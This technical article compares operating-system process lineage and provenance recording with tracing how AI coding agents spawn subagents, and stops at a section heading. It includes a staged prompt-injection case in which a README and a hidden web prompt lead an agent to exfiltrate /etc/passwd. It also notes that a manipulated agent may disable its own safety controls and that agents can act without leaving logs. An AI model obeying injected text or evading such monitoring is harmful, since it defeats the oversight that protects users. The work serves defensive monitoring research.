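# Operating-system process lineage as a model for recording how AI agents spawn other agents

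## What are process trees and provenance graphs?

Process lineage is the record of which running program started which other one. Operating systems keep part of this record while they run, and security software saves it for later. Over the past two decades, researchers have extended it into provenance graphs, which also include the files and network connections through which programs influence one another. Investigators use both to work out how a break-in happened, often after the programs responsible have stopped running. AI agents now start other agents, and anyone investigating an agent's conduct similarly needs to know where that agent came from and what it started out with.

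### Processes and their parents

A process is a running instance of a program. The operating system gives each process its own memory and a number, called the process identifier or PID. The program is a file on disk, and if ten people run it at once on the same machine, there are ten processes.

On Unix-like systems such as Linux, a process typically starts when an existing process, its parent, makes the `fork` system call. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then creates a near-copy of the parent, called the child. The child usually calls `execve`, which replaces the copied program with a different one from disk but keeps the same process ID (PID). After the child exits, the kernel keeps a small entry for it until the parent collects its exit status. The kernel then deletes the entry and may give the same PID to a later process.

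*Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) breaks the command `sort a > b`, which sorts the lines of file a into file b, into its system calls. A fork creates the process, the process opens b for output, an exec call loads the sort program, the program reads a and writes b, and the process closes both files. File b can be open before the sort program starts because exec changes the program but keeps the same process.

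Every process except the first has a parent, so processes form a tree. A process listing on a live machine shows only the current tree. It omits a process that ran for half a second ten minutes ago, so keeping such processes in the tree requires a tool that records each creation and exit as it occurs. The tree also covers only one kind of influence, the creation of one process by another. If one process writes a script and another runs it an hour later, the first need not be an ancestor of the second.

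### From a tree to a graph

Provenance originally meant the documents that describe the origin and ownership of a work of art (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, 2017). In computing, *A Primer on Provenance* (Carata, Akoush and colleagues) defines it as a graph of the relationships among everything that contributed to the existence of a piece of data: sources, processing steps, context and dependencies. For a whole machine, the nodes are processes, files and connections, and a directed edge joins two nodes where one created, read, wrote or otherwise influenced the other. The process tree is the part of this graph whose edges show which process created which.

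A log of six events is enough to build one. In the table an arrow runs from cause to effect.

| Time | Event | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process 210, a shell, creates process 305 | 210 → 305 |
| 2 | Process 305 starts the program stored in the file `collect` | `collect` → 305 |
| 3 | Process 305 writes the file `out.csv` | 305 → `out.csv` |
| 4 | Process 305 exits | none |
| 5 | Process 412 reads `out.csv` | `out.csv` → 412 |
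| 6 | Process 412 sends data to an outside address | 412 → connection |

Suppose that an administrator notices the connection at time 7 and wants to know what led to it. The standard procedure comes from BackTracker, a tool that Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan first presented in 2003. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) starts from the "detection point", which is whatever on the machine alerted the administrator, and reads the log backwards from its end. Each object added to the graph has a time threshold, the latest time at which an event affecting it could still be relevant. An event is added only if it affects an object already in the graph and happens before that object's threshold.

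The detection point here is the connection, with threshold 7. The event at time 6 affects the connection, so process 412 joins the graph with threshold 6. The file `out.csv` influenced 412 at time 5, so it joins with threshold 5. The exit at time 4 influenced nothing, so it adds no edge. Process 305 wrote the file at time 3, so 305 joins with threshold 3. The event at time 2 adds `collect`, the program that 305 ran, and the event at time 1 adds process 210, the shell that created 305. This walk from one event back to everything that could have caused it is called a backward trace.

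The result has six objects and five edges. One of the objects is process 305, which had exited before any other process read its file. A process listing at time 7 could show 210 and 412 but not 305. The process tree would not have helped much either, because the log contains no parentage that connects 412 with 305, only the file. The thresholds would also exclude a read of some other file by the shell at time 4, because the shell's only relevant act was to create 305 at time 1, and nothing it read afterwards could have affected 305 through that act.

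A forward trace from `collect` through the same graph would find everything that the program went on to affect. An investigator often wants to trace backward first to find the entry point, then forward to find the damage.

### What BackTracker showed

An influence can last for a period of time. Two processes that share memory can affect each other at any time while they share it, and logging each access is difficult. King and Chen give such an influence an interval, from time *x* to time *y*. If the affected object has threshold *t*, the source joins the graph when *x* < *t*, and its own threshold becomes the smaller of *t* and *y*. For example, if a process writes to a file over the interval 1 to 7 and the file's threshold is 5, the process joins with threshold 5, because anything that happened to the process after time 5 could not have affected the file by time 5.

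An edge in this graph means that one object could have affected another. It does not prove that it did, or that it determined the outcome. King and Chen also distinguish affecting an object from controlling it. BackTracker logs the events that give an attacker the most control, such as creating a process, starting a program, and reading or writing a file. It leaves out weak influences, such as listing a directory. Otherwise, a process that lists the shared folder `/tmp` would depend on every process that had ever created, renamed or deleted a file there.

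They argue that these can be left out because an attacker can hardly complete a task through weak influences alone. The appearance of a new file name does not generally make an existing program perform arbitrary tasks. An attacker could write a program that responds this way, but writing and running it are strong events, which the log already records.

The tool did well on a small test of three real attacks and one simulated one. King and Chen ran a honeypot, a machine deliberately left open to attack, and in 24 hours in March 2003 its log recorded 155,344 objects and 1,204,166 events. A backward trace from an altered login program cut this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events. That was still far too much to read, so they filtered out such things as files that processes had read but not written, which left 24 objects and 28 events. Choosing the filters took some judgement, and King and Chen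 acknowledge that some can remove a vital link. The tool slowed the heaviest workload by 9 percent and logged 1.2 gigabytes a day from it.

In a second attack on the same machine, the intruder made the Apache web server create a command shell, downloaded and unpacked an executable, and ran it, apparently to gain full administrator rights. King and Chen had noticed only the final process, which appeared in a process listing. They then followed the creation edges back to the web server and used the file edges to find where the executable had come from.

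### Later systems, and the commercial tools

In 2006, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues at Harvard described PASS, the Provenance-Aware Storage System, which was designed to give the full ancestry of any file it held without effort from the user. One of the researchers had spent several hours making a figure for a paper by trial and error, and the recorded provenance supplied the steps to reproduce it. Users could also find out why two apparently identical runs of a command gave different results, because PASS kept the settings for each run. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues also mention intrusion analysis as one of several uses.

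Some earlier work defined provenance as the execution history behind a persistent object, in practice a file. Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues (2012) argued in *Hi-Fi* that this definition is too narrow for forensic work. In their invented example, a worm infects a web server and leaves a background process that contacts the attacker at intervals. The administrator notices the outgoing connections, traces one back to the background process and from there to the compromised part of the web server, then follows the graph forward to the program the worm has altered. The background process may never have contributed to any file, and if the record had omitted it for that reason, the trace could not have reached the break-in. Hi-Fi therefore recorded short-lived objects as well as persistent ones, from early in the kernel's start-up until shutdown, and aimed to show what had happened on the whole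 machine.

Bates, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, present Linux Provenance Modules, which are meant to keep such a record trustworthy even after an intruder gets onto the machine. They assume the attacker will try to delete records, insert false ones or find activity that the recorder misses. They report a slowdown of as little as 2.7 percent. Their graphs differ from BackTracker's in that edges point backwards, from an object to what produced it, and each write to an object adds a new node with a higher version number. If a malicious program reads a start-up file and then rewrites it, the graph has version 0, which the program used, and version 1, which it generated.

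CamFlow, which followed in 2017, was designed to be easier to maintain. Two members of the team had worked on PASS and Linux Provenance Modules, where they struggled to keep up with new operating-system releases and eventually abandoned the code as unmaintainable. Pasquier and colleagues wanted to know whether this kind of capture could keep working through ordinary kernel updates and run in commercial clouds. CamFlow used facilities that Linux already had and let users choose which parts of the record to collect. By publication, the team had already upgraded it several more times than either predecessor.

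The *ProvMark* paper (2019), which presents a benchmarking system for provenance recorders, lists these systems alongside others such as SPADE, OPUS and Inspector, and notes that together they cover Windows and Android as well as Linux and BSD. The field was small for a long time. *SoK*, a 2023 survey by Inam, Chen and colleagues, counted as many papers on system auditing at notable conferences in 2018 alone as in 2004 through 2014 combined. It credits BackTracker with first showing that provenance could be used to investigate intrusions.

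Commercial endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools developed separately from the academic projects. They record process, file and network events on a company's computers and raise alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Short History of EDR* traces them to the incident-response teams that companies hired after a breach, and to tools such as Facebook's osquery that let technical staff inspect their own networks. SANS's profile *Dr. Anton Chuvakin* credits Chuvakin, a former analyst at the research firm Gartner, with the original term, "EDR". According to IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?*, Gartner first recognised the category in 2013, and the tools now collect data continuously, analyse it in real time and can act on a threat automatically. Their makers needed to detect attacks in progress, a more urgent problem than the one the academic researchers were working on.

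Lineage helps to answer that because an unusual parent is often a bad sign. *Process Lineage Analysis*, an entry in the catalogue of defensive techniques from the US non-profit MITRE, describes the method as examining a process's ancestors and siblings, along with details such as how long each ran and in what order. Microsoft Word seldom has a good reason to start a command shell, so a shell with Word as its parent is worth investigating. The definition doesn't include files or connections, so this is a method for trees, and it would not have linked process 412 to process 305 in the six-event log.

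### Agents with ancestors

An AI agent needs a program around the model, called the harness, which calls the model, executes the tools the model selects and keeps the conversation history. At each step the model receives its context, a text containing instructions, history and the results of earlier tool use. An agent instance is one run of a model in a harness, with its own context and a definite start and end. When one instance starts another, the new one is a subagent. The subagent may begin with a short brief that the first instance wrote or with a copy of the first instance's entire context, which is called a context fork.

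An investigator wants to know which of these happened because it changes where to look next. Suppose an instance deletes the wrong files because of a misleading passage on a web page in its context. If the instance was a context fork and the passage was there before the copy, the original instance has the same passage in its context, and so does any other fork made after the passage arrived. If the instance started from a fresh brief, the passage came either from the brief, which is a page of text that a person can check, or from something the instance read later. Ancestry also matters when someone shuts down a misbehaving agent, because they will want to know what else it has started.

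A single invented case, with five instances, brings most of the difficulties together.

| Instance | How it starts | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Already running | Harness process 4100 |
| B | A starts it with a fresh written brief | Inside process 4100 |
| C | A branches it from a copy of A's own context | Inside process 4100 |
| D | B starts it | A new container |
| E | A scheduled job that D set up starts it, after A, B, C and D have ended | A new process that the scheduler creates |

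A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest of the machine, typically with its own view of files and PIDs. In this case, C also starts a shell while it is active. The shell writes a file, which E reads much later.

Suppose that E does something alarming and the investigator has a complete operating-system log, including events inside the container. The process tree correctly gives E's parent as the scheduler, but this is of little use. A backward trace is more useful. One path leads from E to the file it read, then to the shell that wrote the file, then to process 4100. Another leads from E through the scheduler to the job entry, then to D's process in the container, and from there back towards 4100. The first four instances have all ended, but as with process 305, this doesn't affect the trace.

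BackTracker ignored directory listings on the grounds that a file name does not make existing programs take up arbitrary tasks. This reasoning carries over less well to AI agents. When an agent lists a folder, the file names enter its context, and a name that reads like an instruction could change what the agent does next.

King and Chen also point out that an operating-system log cannot distinguish objects within an application, so it has to treat the application as a whole. That was tolerable for a web server in 2003. Here, agents A, B and C all run in process 4100, so the trace shows which process started the shell but not which of the three agents was responsible.

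## Is an AI agent instance the same thing as a process?

An agent instance sometimes corresponds to a single process, but in current products it often doesn't. Several agents can share one process, and one agent can start dozens of processes in a few seconds. A conversation that stops in one process can continue the next day in another. Some agents have no process on the user's machine because they run on somebody else's server.

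### One agent, many brief processes

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI show the mismatch most clearly. The model runs on the provider's servers, while the harness runs on the user's machine. When the model generates a command, the harness starts a shell to run it and sends the output back. *Monitoring Commands Executed by Claude Code with eBPF*, by the programmer haolipeng, gives an example in which Claude Code (PID 1000) starts a shell (PID 1001) to run `git status`.

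Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, studied this cycle in all three products for the security company Sysdig. In one session they captured, the agent went around the loop five times in ten seconds. Each time, the harness started a new shell to run a single command, then contacted the model again after the shell exited. The developer saw one response, while the kernel recorded 64 `execve` events, about 13 per loop, and a process tree several levels deep. Hernández and Lo Prete don't explain what the 64 programs were. This is one session, reported by a company that sells monitoring for such systems, so it illustrates the mismatch but doesn't establish a typical rate.

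They also found that the three harnesses look different as processes. Claude Code ran as a program bundled with Bun, which executes JavaScript, and Codex ran as a standalone program with its own file path. Gemini CLI ran as a script in the machine's shared Node.js interpreter, so the executable alone could not distinguish it from other Node.js programs. The researchers therefore had to map each product's installation before their software could recognise it. Such a map may soon become outdated, because haolipeng describes Claude Code as a Node.js program.

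Many tool calls may not start a process. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company logged what the agent in Cursor, a code editor, did on more than 1,100 of its own machines in 2026. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. A harness can read a file without running another program, and when it does, the process tree gains no entry. A provenance graph would still record an edge from the file to the harness.

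The model's part of the work leaves even less evidence on the user's machine. A log there can show the harness's connection to the provider, but not how the model chose its next step. Hernández and Lo Prete acknowledge this for prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. The injection takes effect inside the model, so they look for the files, programs and connections the agent uses afterwards.

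### Where current products run their subagents

Software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March that many coding agents now support subagents. The makers of the three products differ in how clearly they describe the processes involved.

| What starts | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Code subagent | In its parent's session, apparently in the same process |
| Claude Code teammate, default setting | Inside the lead agent's process |
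| Claude Code teammate, split panes | In a separate terminal pane, with its own process |
| Claude Code background session | In its own process, under a supervisor |
| Codex subagent | In a thread, very likely in the process that hosts its parent |
| Gemini CLI local subagent | In the main session, probably in the same process |
| Gemini CLI remote subagent | On another service, with no agent process on the user's machine |

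Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes subagents as working within a single session, each with its own context, ID and transcript file. A subagent can start others, down to five levels below the main conversation. Claude Code also has an experimental feature in which a lead agent starts teammates that can message one another. According to Anthropic's *Agent teams*, teammates run "in-process" unless the user chooses otherwise, and a teammate's background work cannot continue after the lead's process ends.

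Two OpenAI documents together imply that a parent agent and its subagents share a process, although OpenAI doesn't put it that way. *Unlocking the Codex harness* describes the Codex App Server as a long-lived process that hosts "core threads", with one session for each thread. A thread here is a conversation with its own history and need not be an operating-system thread. *Subagents* uses the term "agent threads" for subagents and gives a default limit of six open at once, with one level of nesting.

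Codex also keeps its own lineage tree, which has no equivalent in the operating system. *Codex Source Dive (III)*, luna-shi's outside reading of the source code, describes a subagent as a persistent child thread with a path such as `/root/schema_audit`. Codex saves the link from parent to child so that it can rebuild the tree when a session resumes.

In Gemini CLI, the main agent calls a subagent as if it were a tool. Google's *Subagents* describes each subagent as running in a separate context loop within the main session, unable to call other subagents. This suggests that subagents share the main agent's process, though Google refers to sessions rather than processes. One built-in subagent operates a web browser, and using it normally starts new processes for Chrome and a helper program, which serve as the subagent's tools. The user can instead have it attach to a copy of Chrome that is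 already running, in which case the browser process is older than the subagent using it.

Gemini CLI can also delegate work to agents on other machines through the Agent2Agent protocol. On the user's machine, such an agent appears only as a network connection. Google's *Remote Subagents* explains that Gemini CLI sends this traffic through a proxy if the user has configured one. The local log would then show a connection to the proxy instead of to the remote agent.

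### One conversation, several processes

Claude Code's background sessions come closest to one process per agent. A user can start several and close the terminal while they keep working. According to Anthropic's *Agent view*, each session is its own process under a supervisor, a service that keeps the sessions running. The match isn't exact, because the supervisor runs each session's terminal in an additional process.

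A session can also outlast its process. If a session has finished or is waiting for a message, and nobody has attached to it for about an hour, the supervisor stops its process. The conversation stays on disk, and when the user replies, perhaps days later, the session continues in a new process. The supervisor also moves idle sessions to new processes after a software update. Background subagents carry over to the new process with the session that started them, which is the main reason to think they run inside the session's process.

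An investigator could therefore find the first half of a conversation's commands under one PID and the second half under another. The transcript links the two halves, but the process tree doesn't show that they belong together. Anthropic describes resuming a Claude Code subagent as a new run under the same agent ID, which leaves open whether a record should list one instance or two. Claude Code does try to prevent two processes from using the same conversation at once, by refusing to open a stopped background session if another process already has the saved conversation open.

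### Two trees for the same five agents

The five agents in the running example produce one tree of processes and another of agents. Suppose process 4100 uses a container service to start D's container, as is common, which makes the service the parent of D's process. A complete log of process creation then gives the tree below, which omits any intermediate processes. The kernel does not supply the labels A to E.

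```
first process
├── process 4100 (harness for A, B and C)
│   └── shell
├── container service
│   └── D's harness process
└── scheduler
    └── E's harness process
```

The agents' tree records which instance started which.

```
A
├── B (fresh brief)
│   └── D (new container)
│       └── E (through a scheduled job)
└── C (copy of A's context)
```

None of the edges below appears in both trees.

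| Edge | Kernel's tree | Agents' tree |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | No, both are in process 4100 | Yes |
| A → C | No, both are in process 4100 | Yes |
| B → D | No, D's process has the container service as its parent | Yes |
| D → E | No, E's process has the scheduler as its parent | Yes, if the record covers scheduled jobs |
| Process 4100 → shell | Yes | No, the shell is not an agent |
| Container service → D's process | Yes | No |
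| Scheduler → E's process | Yes | No |

The trees would match slightly better if process 4100 created D's process directly, because the kernel's tree would then have an edge from 4100 to D's process. That edge would be consistent with B having started D, but it would be the same if A or C had started D.

The kernel's tree has no separate entries for B and C, so it cannot show which of them began with a copy of A's context. The agents' tree can, but it leaves out the shell, so it cannot show where the file that E read came from. Neither tree connects C with E.

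### Can ancestry identify the agent responsible?

Hernández and Lo Prete make a good case for recording events in the kernel. A coding agent's safety controls run with the same privileges as the agent, often in the same process, so an agent manipulated by an attacker may switch them off. Monitoring in the kernel doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. They add that kernel monitoring exposes process ancestry, which helps with attribution.

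They use "attribution" to mean recognising that a process belongs to, say, Claude Code rather than to some other program built on Bun. Process ancestry can work well for this. One of their detection rules raises an alert when a process outside the agent's process family reads or writes the agent's configuration directory, where the product keeps its access tokens. This kind of attribution doesn't depend on which subagent a process in the family was working for.

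An investigation of A, B and C needs to identify which of them started a program, and haolipeng's monitor shows why process ancestry can't do that. The user gives the monitor the harness's PID. Whenever a program starts, the monitor checks the new process's parent, then the parent's parent, and so on for up to ten levels, and it reports the command if it reaches the harness. Given PID 4100, it would get from C's shell to the harness in one step. It would do the same if A or B had started the shell, because the parent would still be process 4100. Searching beyond ten levels wouldn't help, because the shell's ancestry contains no entry for any of the three.

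A full provenance graph has the same weakness and could mislead here. Suppose B reads a file containing planted instructions, and C then starts its shell. The graph has an edge from the file to process 4100 and a later edge from 4100 to the shell. A backward trace from the shell would reach the file even if nothing from the file had entered C's context.

Timing sometimes helps identify which subagent started the shell. Claude Code hooks can run a script whenever a subagent starts or stops, and a foreground subagent blocks the main conversation until it finishes. If only one subagent was active when the shell started, and the main conversation was waiting for it, that subagent is the likely source. But Claude Code now runs subagents in the background by default, alongside the main conversation, and Google's *Subagents have arrived in Gemini CLI* describes running several in parallel. If B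 and C were both active, the start and stop times would not be enough to identify which one started the shell.

The working directory can be a better clue. A user can set a Claude Code subagent to work in a separate copy of the code repository, called a worktree, where its shell commands then run. With a kernel log that includes working directories, an investigator could distinguish the shells of two subagents with different worktrees, even though both shells have the same parent. The investigator would still need the harness's records to learn which worktree belonged to which subagent. Many subagents also have no worktree of their own.

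According to Elastic, endpoint detection tools cannot tell an agent's actions from the developer's, because the agent acts under the developer's account, inside processes the developer launched. This sounds stronger than Hernández and Lo Prete's finding, but Elastic was studying Cursor, where a person and an agent can work in the same editor. Process ancestry is more useful when the harness is a separate program that does little except run the agent.

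Elastic addressed this by recording events in the application. Cursor can run an outside program at set points, including when a subagent starts or stops, and Elastic used this to log each tool call with the user, machine, session and command. But its sample log entry has no field for a PID. To match that entry to a process, an investigator would have to compare the machine, time and command text, and the match could be ambiguous if two agents ran the same command at nearly the same time. AgentSight, a research monitor, attempts a similar match between model traffic and system events.

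### What if every subagent had its own process?

Developers could remove much of the ambiguity by giving each subagent a separate process. In the running example, B and C would then have their own PIDs, and the shell's parent would be C's process. Existing kernel logs would show which subagent started the shell.

Messages between agents would also be easier to trace. Members of a Claude Code team communicate through mailbox files, one for each agent. If B and C had separate processes, a provenance graph could show B's process writing to C's mailbox and C's process reading it. When all the agents share process 4100, the same process writes and reads the message.

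Claude Code can run agents as separate processes in two ways, but neither makes the kernel's process tree fully match the tree of agents. A background session has the supervisor as its parent, whichever agent or person asked for it. In split-pane mode, the parent may be the terminal program that creates the panes instead of the lead agent. The kernel's tree would show the right parent only if the harness created each subagent's process itself.

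Separate processes also use more of the machine's resources. The supervisor stops idle sessions for this reason, and if memory stays low it can stop even those the user has pinned to keep them running. Anthropic also gives low memory as a possible cause when a session's process exits before it finishes starting. A user with three subagents may never notice the extra memory use, but it could be a good reason for someone running dozens at once to keep them in one process.

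Anthropic warns that agent teams use many more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, than a single session does, because each teammate has its own context. This applies in either mode, so the extra token use is not a difference between the modes.

A process boundary can make lineage clearer, but a less obvious drawback is that the harness must pass settings to each new process correctly, or the subagent will have the wrong configuration. A user can restrict which settings files the lead agent loads, but teammates in split panes loaded all of them anyway until a later version fixed this. An earlier version also failed to pass on the lead's effort setting. The first mistake matters more, since a subagent could have started under rules that the user had deliberately excluded.

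Split panes also require particular terminal software and don't work in VS Code's built-in terminal, and a pane's session can persist after the agents have finished. These problems are specific to split panes, since background sessions don't need an open terminal.

Even if every subagent ran in its own process, its conversation would not have a permanent PID. If C stopped and later resumed in a new process, the kernel would record a second process with a different PID and perhaps a different parent. An investigator would still need the agent's own ID, recorded each time the agent started, to connect the two processes.

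## At which layer should lineage be captured?

The capture layer is the place in the software where a tool records events. If the software no longer distinguishes agent C from the other agents at that layer, the log can show that process 4100 started the shell, but not that agent C did.

A command can be recorded at several layers. C's model returns a response that contains the command. The harness handles the response as part of C's conversation, then starts a shell by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel. The kernel looks up the requested file, checks permissions and loads the program. A tool can record the event in the harness, when the system call enters the kernel, or further inside the kernel.

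### System calls

PASS intercepted system calls. The 2006 version, by Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues, attached records to processes and files as the calls came in. On `execve`, it attached to the process a reference to the program file, along with the process's arguments, PID and environment variables (named settings that a program inherits from its parent). On `read`, it attached a reference to the file to the process, and on `write`, it attached a reference to the process to the file. After `sort a > b`, the record on `b` therefore leads to the sort process, whose record leads to `a`.

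PASS did not track data inside a process, so anything a process had read became a possible source of whatever it wrote later. The team was baffled at first to find `/bin/mount`, the program that attaches disks, in the ancestry of a sorted file. It was there because the standard C library often reads the list of attached disks, which `mount` had updated.

*Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues, 2009) presented a second version, PASSv2, which intercepted ten system calls. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many other early provenance tools relied on audit systems such as Linux's own, and that transferring each record from the kernel to an ordinary program added to their overhead.

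A well-known weakness of recording at this boundary is that an argument can change between the monitor's read and the kernel's. A system call often contains the memory address of a file name, not the name itself. Suppose a monitor reads and logs the name `/tmp/report`, and another thread of the same program then changes it to `/etc/passwd` before the kernel reads it. The kernel opens the password file, but the log shows `/tmp/report`. Pohly and colleagues quote the designers of Linux Security Modules, who objected that system-call interception "is not race-free".

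Interception also misses actions that the kernel takes itself, because the kernel doesn't make system calls. When a process runs a script, for example, the kernel starts the script's interpreter, and a log of system calls omits that step.

### Hooks inside the kernel

Linux Security Modules is a framework for adding access rules to Linux. Just before the kernel acts on an object such as a file or socket, it runs a hook, which is a function that a security module supplies. Hi-Fi and CamFlow use these hooks to record events. By the time a hook runs, the kernel has already found the file, so changing the file's name in memory no longer affects the record. When a program starts, Hi-Fi records its arguments, its environment and the inode number of its file. The inode number identifies the file by the kernel's own record of it rather than by name.

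These hooks run before the action, so another security module may still block it. Pasquier and colleagues made CamFlow's hook run last so that it doesn't record flows that another module has refused. Agent-Warden, a newer monitor, records a read or write only after it has finished, and only if some data moved.

Kernel hooks still miss reads and writes to shared memory, because a process that has mapped a file into its memory can use the contents without calling the kernel again. A hook can record only the mapping. Hi-Fi records the mapping and assumes that data flowed whenever it could have. CamFlow counts any flow into or out of the process as a flow into or out of the shared memory too. Both approaches avoid missing an influence but include some that never happened.

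Many recent tools use eBPF, a Linux facility that lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel after the kernel has checked them for safety. An eBPF program can attach to a security hook, a system call, a function in an application's library, or a tracepoint, which is a fixed marker in the kernel's code for an event such as a process starting. Tools that use eBPF can therefore capture lineage at different layers.

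Four of the older systems were all tested by building the Linux kernel, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| System | Capture layer | Slowdown when building Linux | Largest slowdown listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS (2006) | System calls | 10.5% | 232%, creating 2,500 small files |
| PASSv2 (2009) | System calls | 15.6% | 23.1%, applying source-code patches |
| Hi-Fi (2012) | Kernel hooks | 2.8% | 6.2%, a single `read` call |
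| CamFlow (2017) | Kernel hooks | 2% | 100%, a single `stat` call |

I would be wrong to read this as proof that hooks are cheaper.

The machines were years apart in age, and PASS stored its records in a database inside the kernel, whereas Hi-Fi passed them to an ordinary program. The 23.1 percent overhead arose mainly because PASSv2's records competed with the patches for the disk. A `stat` call took twice as long under CamFlow but still less than a microsecond, although one Redis operation ran 22 percent slower.

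Maintenance may matter more than speed. PASS changed 87 existing kernel source files and CamFlow changed nine, by Pasquier and colleagues' count.

### Keeping cycles out of the graph

A provenance graph can contain an object that is its own ancestor. The 2006 PASS paper gives an example with two processes, P and Q, and two files, a and b. P reads a, Q reads b, P writes b, and then Q writes a. If each file has only one node, the edges form the loop a → P → b → Q → a. Yet Q read b before P wrote to it, so nothing from P reached Q through that file.

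Versions remove the false loop. If each write creates a new version of the file, the graph has two separate paths:

- a, version 0 → P → b, version 1
- b, version 0 → Q → a, version 1

Versions carried a high overhead in the first PASS, so it normally started a new one only when a program closed the file or forced its contents to disk. Before adding a record, it checked the graph for a cycle. If it found one, it merged the processes involved into a single node, so the graph no longer showed which process had done what. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues describe this code as the greatest source of errors in the system. PASSv2 replaced it with a more cautious method that creates new versions using only each object's own dependencies. CamFlow uses an even simpler rule. It creates a new version of a process or file whenever information flows into it.

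When agents share a process, versioning the process helps establish the order of events but not which agent was responsible for them. Suppose C's shell starts from version 8 of process 4100. If B then reads a file of planted instructions, creating version 9, the graph correctly shows that the file had no part in starting the shell. If B had read the file earlier, at version 7, the graph would still contain the misleading path from the file to C's shell.

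### Recording in the harness

The harness can record which agent made a request, because it has to return the result to the right conversation. Elastic relied on this when it logged Cursor's tool calls. Cursor calls Elastic's script through its own hooks, which are unrelated to kernel hooks. Before running a shell command, reading a file or starting a subagent, Cursor waits for the script to allow the action, refuse it or tell Cursor to ask the user.

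Elastic's script always gives permission, and does so before writing the log entry so that a logging fault can't hold up the agent. If the script crashes without replying, Cursor goes ahead by default. This is sensible for a tool that hundreds of developers depend on, but it means an agent can act without leaving a log entry.

Setting up the hooks also caused failures that were easy to miss. Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts, so machines that appeared ready recorded nothing until someone restarted Cursor. A space in the script's path stopped the script from running, with no error. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the hooks.

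Application records can include the reason for an action, but only if someone chooses to collect it. Elastic left out prompts and model responses, partly for privacy, while tracing platforms such as Langfuse record them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, lists several things older provenance models don't fully capture, including the rationale for a tool call, items in an agent's memory and messages between agents. A kernel log may contain the bytes of such a message without identifying it as one.

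The harness does not record what happens after it hands over control. If C runs a script, the hook receives the command that launched the script, but not the files the script opens or the programs it starts. A tracing library can follow the work into another program only if that program also uses the library and receives the same trace identifier.

Elastic doesn't report how much its hook slows Cursor down. Cursor waits for the hook script's reply before each shell command and file read, so the delay probably depends mostly on how quickly the script responds.

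### Why matching names is not enough

The 2009 layering paper is about this split between the application's record and the system's. In one of its examples, researchers at Iowa State University had run about 400 experiments and stored the logs in XML files. A Python program opened all the files to decide which ones to use, then drew a plot. PASSv2 recorded every file as a source of the plot. A recorder inside the Python program could identify which logs had contributed to the plot, but not where those logs had come from. Both records were needed to establish which logs were used and where they originated.

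Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues reject the approach of letting each layer keep its own log and matching the entries by name later, because consistent naming had proved difficult even between systems working at the same layer, and because some objects exist at only one layer. A browser session, for instance, has no file or process of its own. The kernel likewise has no object for agent B or agent C.

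PASSv2 therefore let an application create an object for something the kernel would not otherwise represent, and gave each object a number that it never reused. A modified web browser created an object for each session. When the browser saved a download, it passed the file's contents and the session's number to PASSv2 in a single call. The file stayed linked to the session and the web page even after someone renamed or copied it. A harness could similarly create an object for C and refer to it whenever C started a shell.

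The team originally assumed that an application would never need such an object again after closing it. Their work on Firefox, which restores saved sessions after a restart, led them to add a way to reopen one. An agent conversation that resumes in a new process needs this ability too.

The drawback is that someone has to modify each application. In Firefox, the code that handled page loads was far from the code that wrote files, and linking the two took substantial re-engineering. CamFlow requires less work for programs that already keep logs. The program writes its log to a special file, and CamFlow attaches each line to the version of the process that wrote it. For process 4100, a line naming C would then appear close to the creation of the shell, but someone would still have to infer the connection from their order.

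### AgentSight: matching model traffic to system events

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to collect two streams of events without modifying the harness. One comes from the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, where the monitor can read the text going to and from the model. The other comes from the kernel and includes new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter discards events from processes other than the agent and its descendants.

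The monitor then uses three kinds of evidence to link a model response to a system event:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent's process.
- **Time:** the event follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether anything in it looks suspicious.

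Zheng and colleagues measured how much the monitor slowed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with the monitor and three times without. The slowdown was 3.4 percent for examining a code repository, 4.9 percent for writing code and 0.4 percent for compiling a project, an average of 2.9 percent. The difference for compiling was about a third of a second in 92 seconds, which could easily be chance with so few runs.

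In a staged attack, a project's README file sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which led it to read `/etc/passwd` and send the contents to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the attack from the first page request to the final transfer, and the second model gave it a high attack score. In another case, AgentSight tracked six Claude Code subagents and showed that some were waiting for one another to release locked files.

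These cases show that the combined trace can be useful, but Zheng and colleagues give no figure for how often the matching is correct. Their claim that the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships" is too strong, as an example with B and C shows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | B's model response arrives, containing `npm test` |
| 20 ms | C's model response arrives, containing `npm test` |
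| 50 ms | Process 4100 starts shell 501, which runs `npm test` |
| 70 ms | Process 4100 starts shell 502, which runs `npm test` |

Both shells descend from process 4100 and run identical commands, and both start within 100 milliseconds of both responses, so even the shortest window doesn't separate them. B may have started shell 501 and C shell 502, or the other way round. Matching shells to responses in order of arrival would be a guess, since the harness might take longer to check B's permissions than C's. If shell 502 writes the file that E reads, the investigator won't know whether to examine B's context or C's. Different arguments would show whether B or C started each shell, and different working directories might too, if the monitor recorded them.

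If the harness asks a user to approve a command and the user takes ten seconds, the command starts well outside the window. *AgentLoupe* (2026), which presents a competing monitor, criticises AgentSight for failing on delayed actions and on effects that continue outside the agent's process family.

### Agent-Warden: following influence through files

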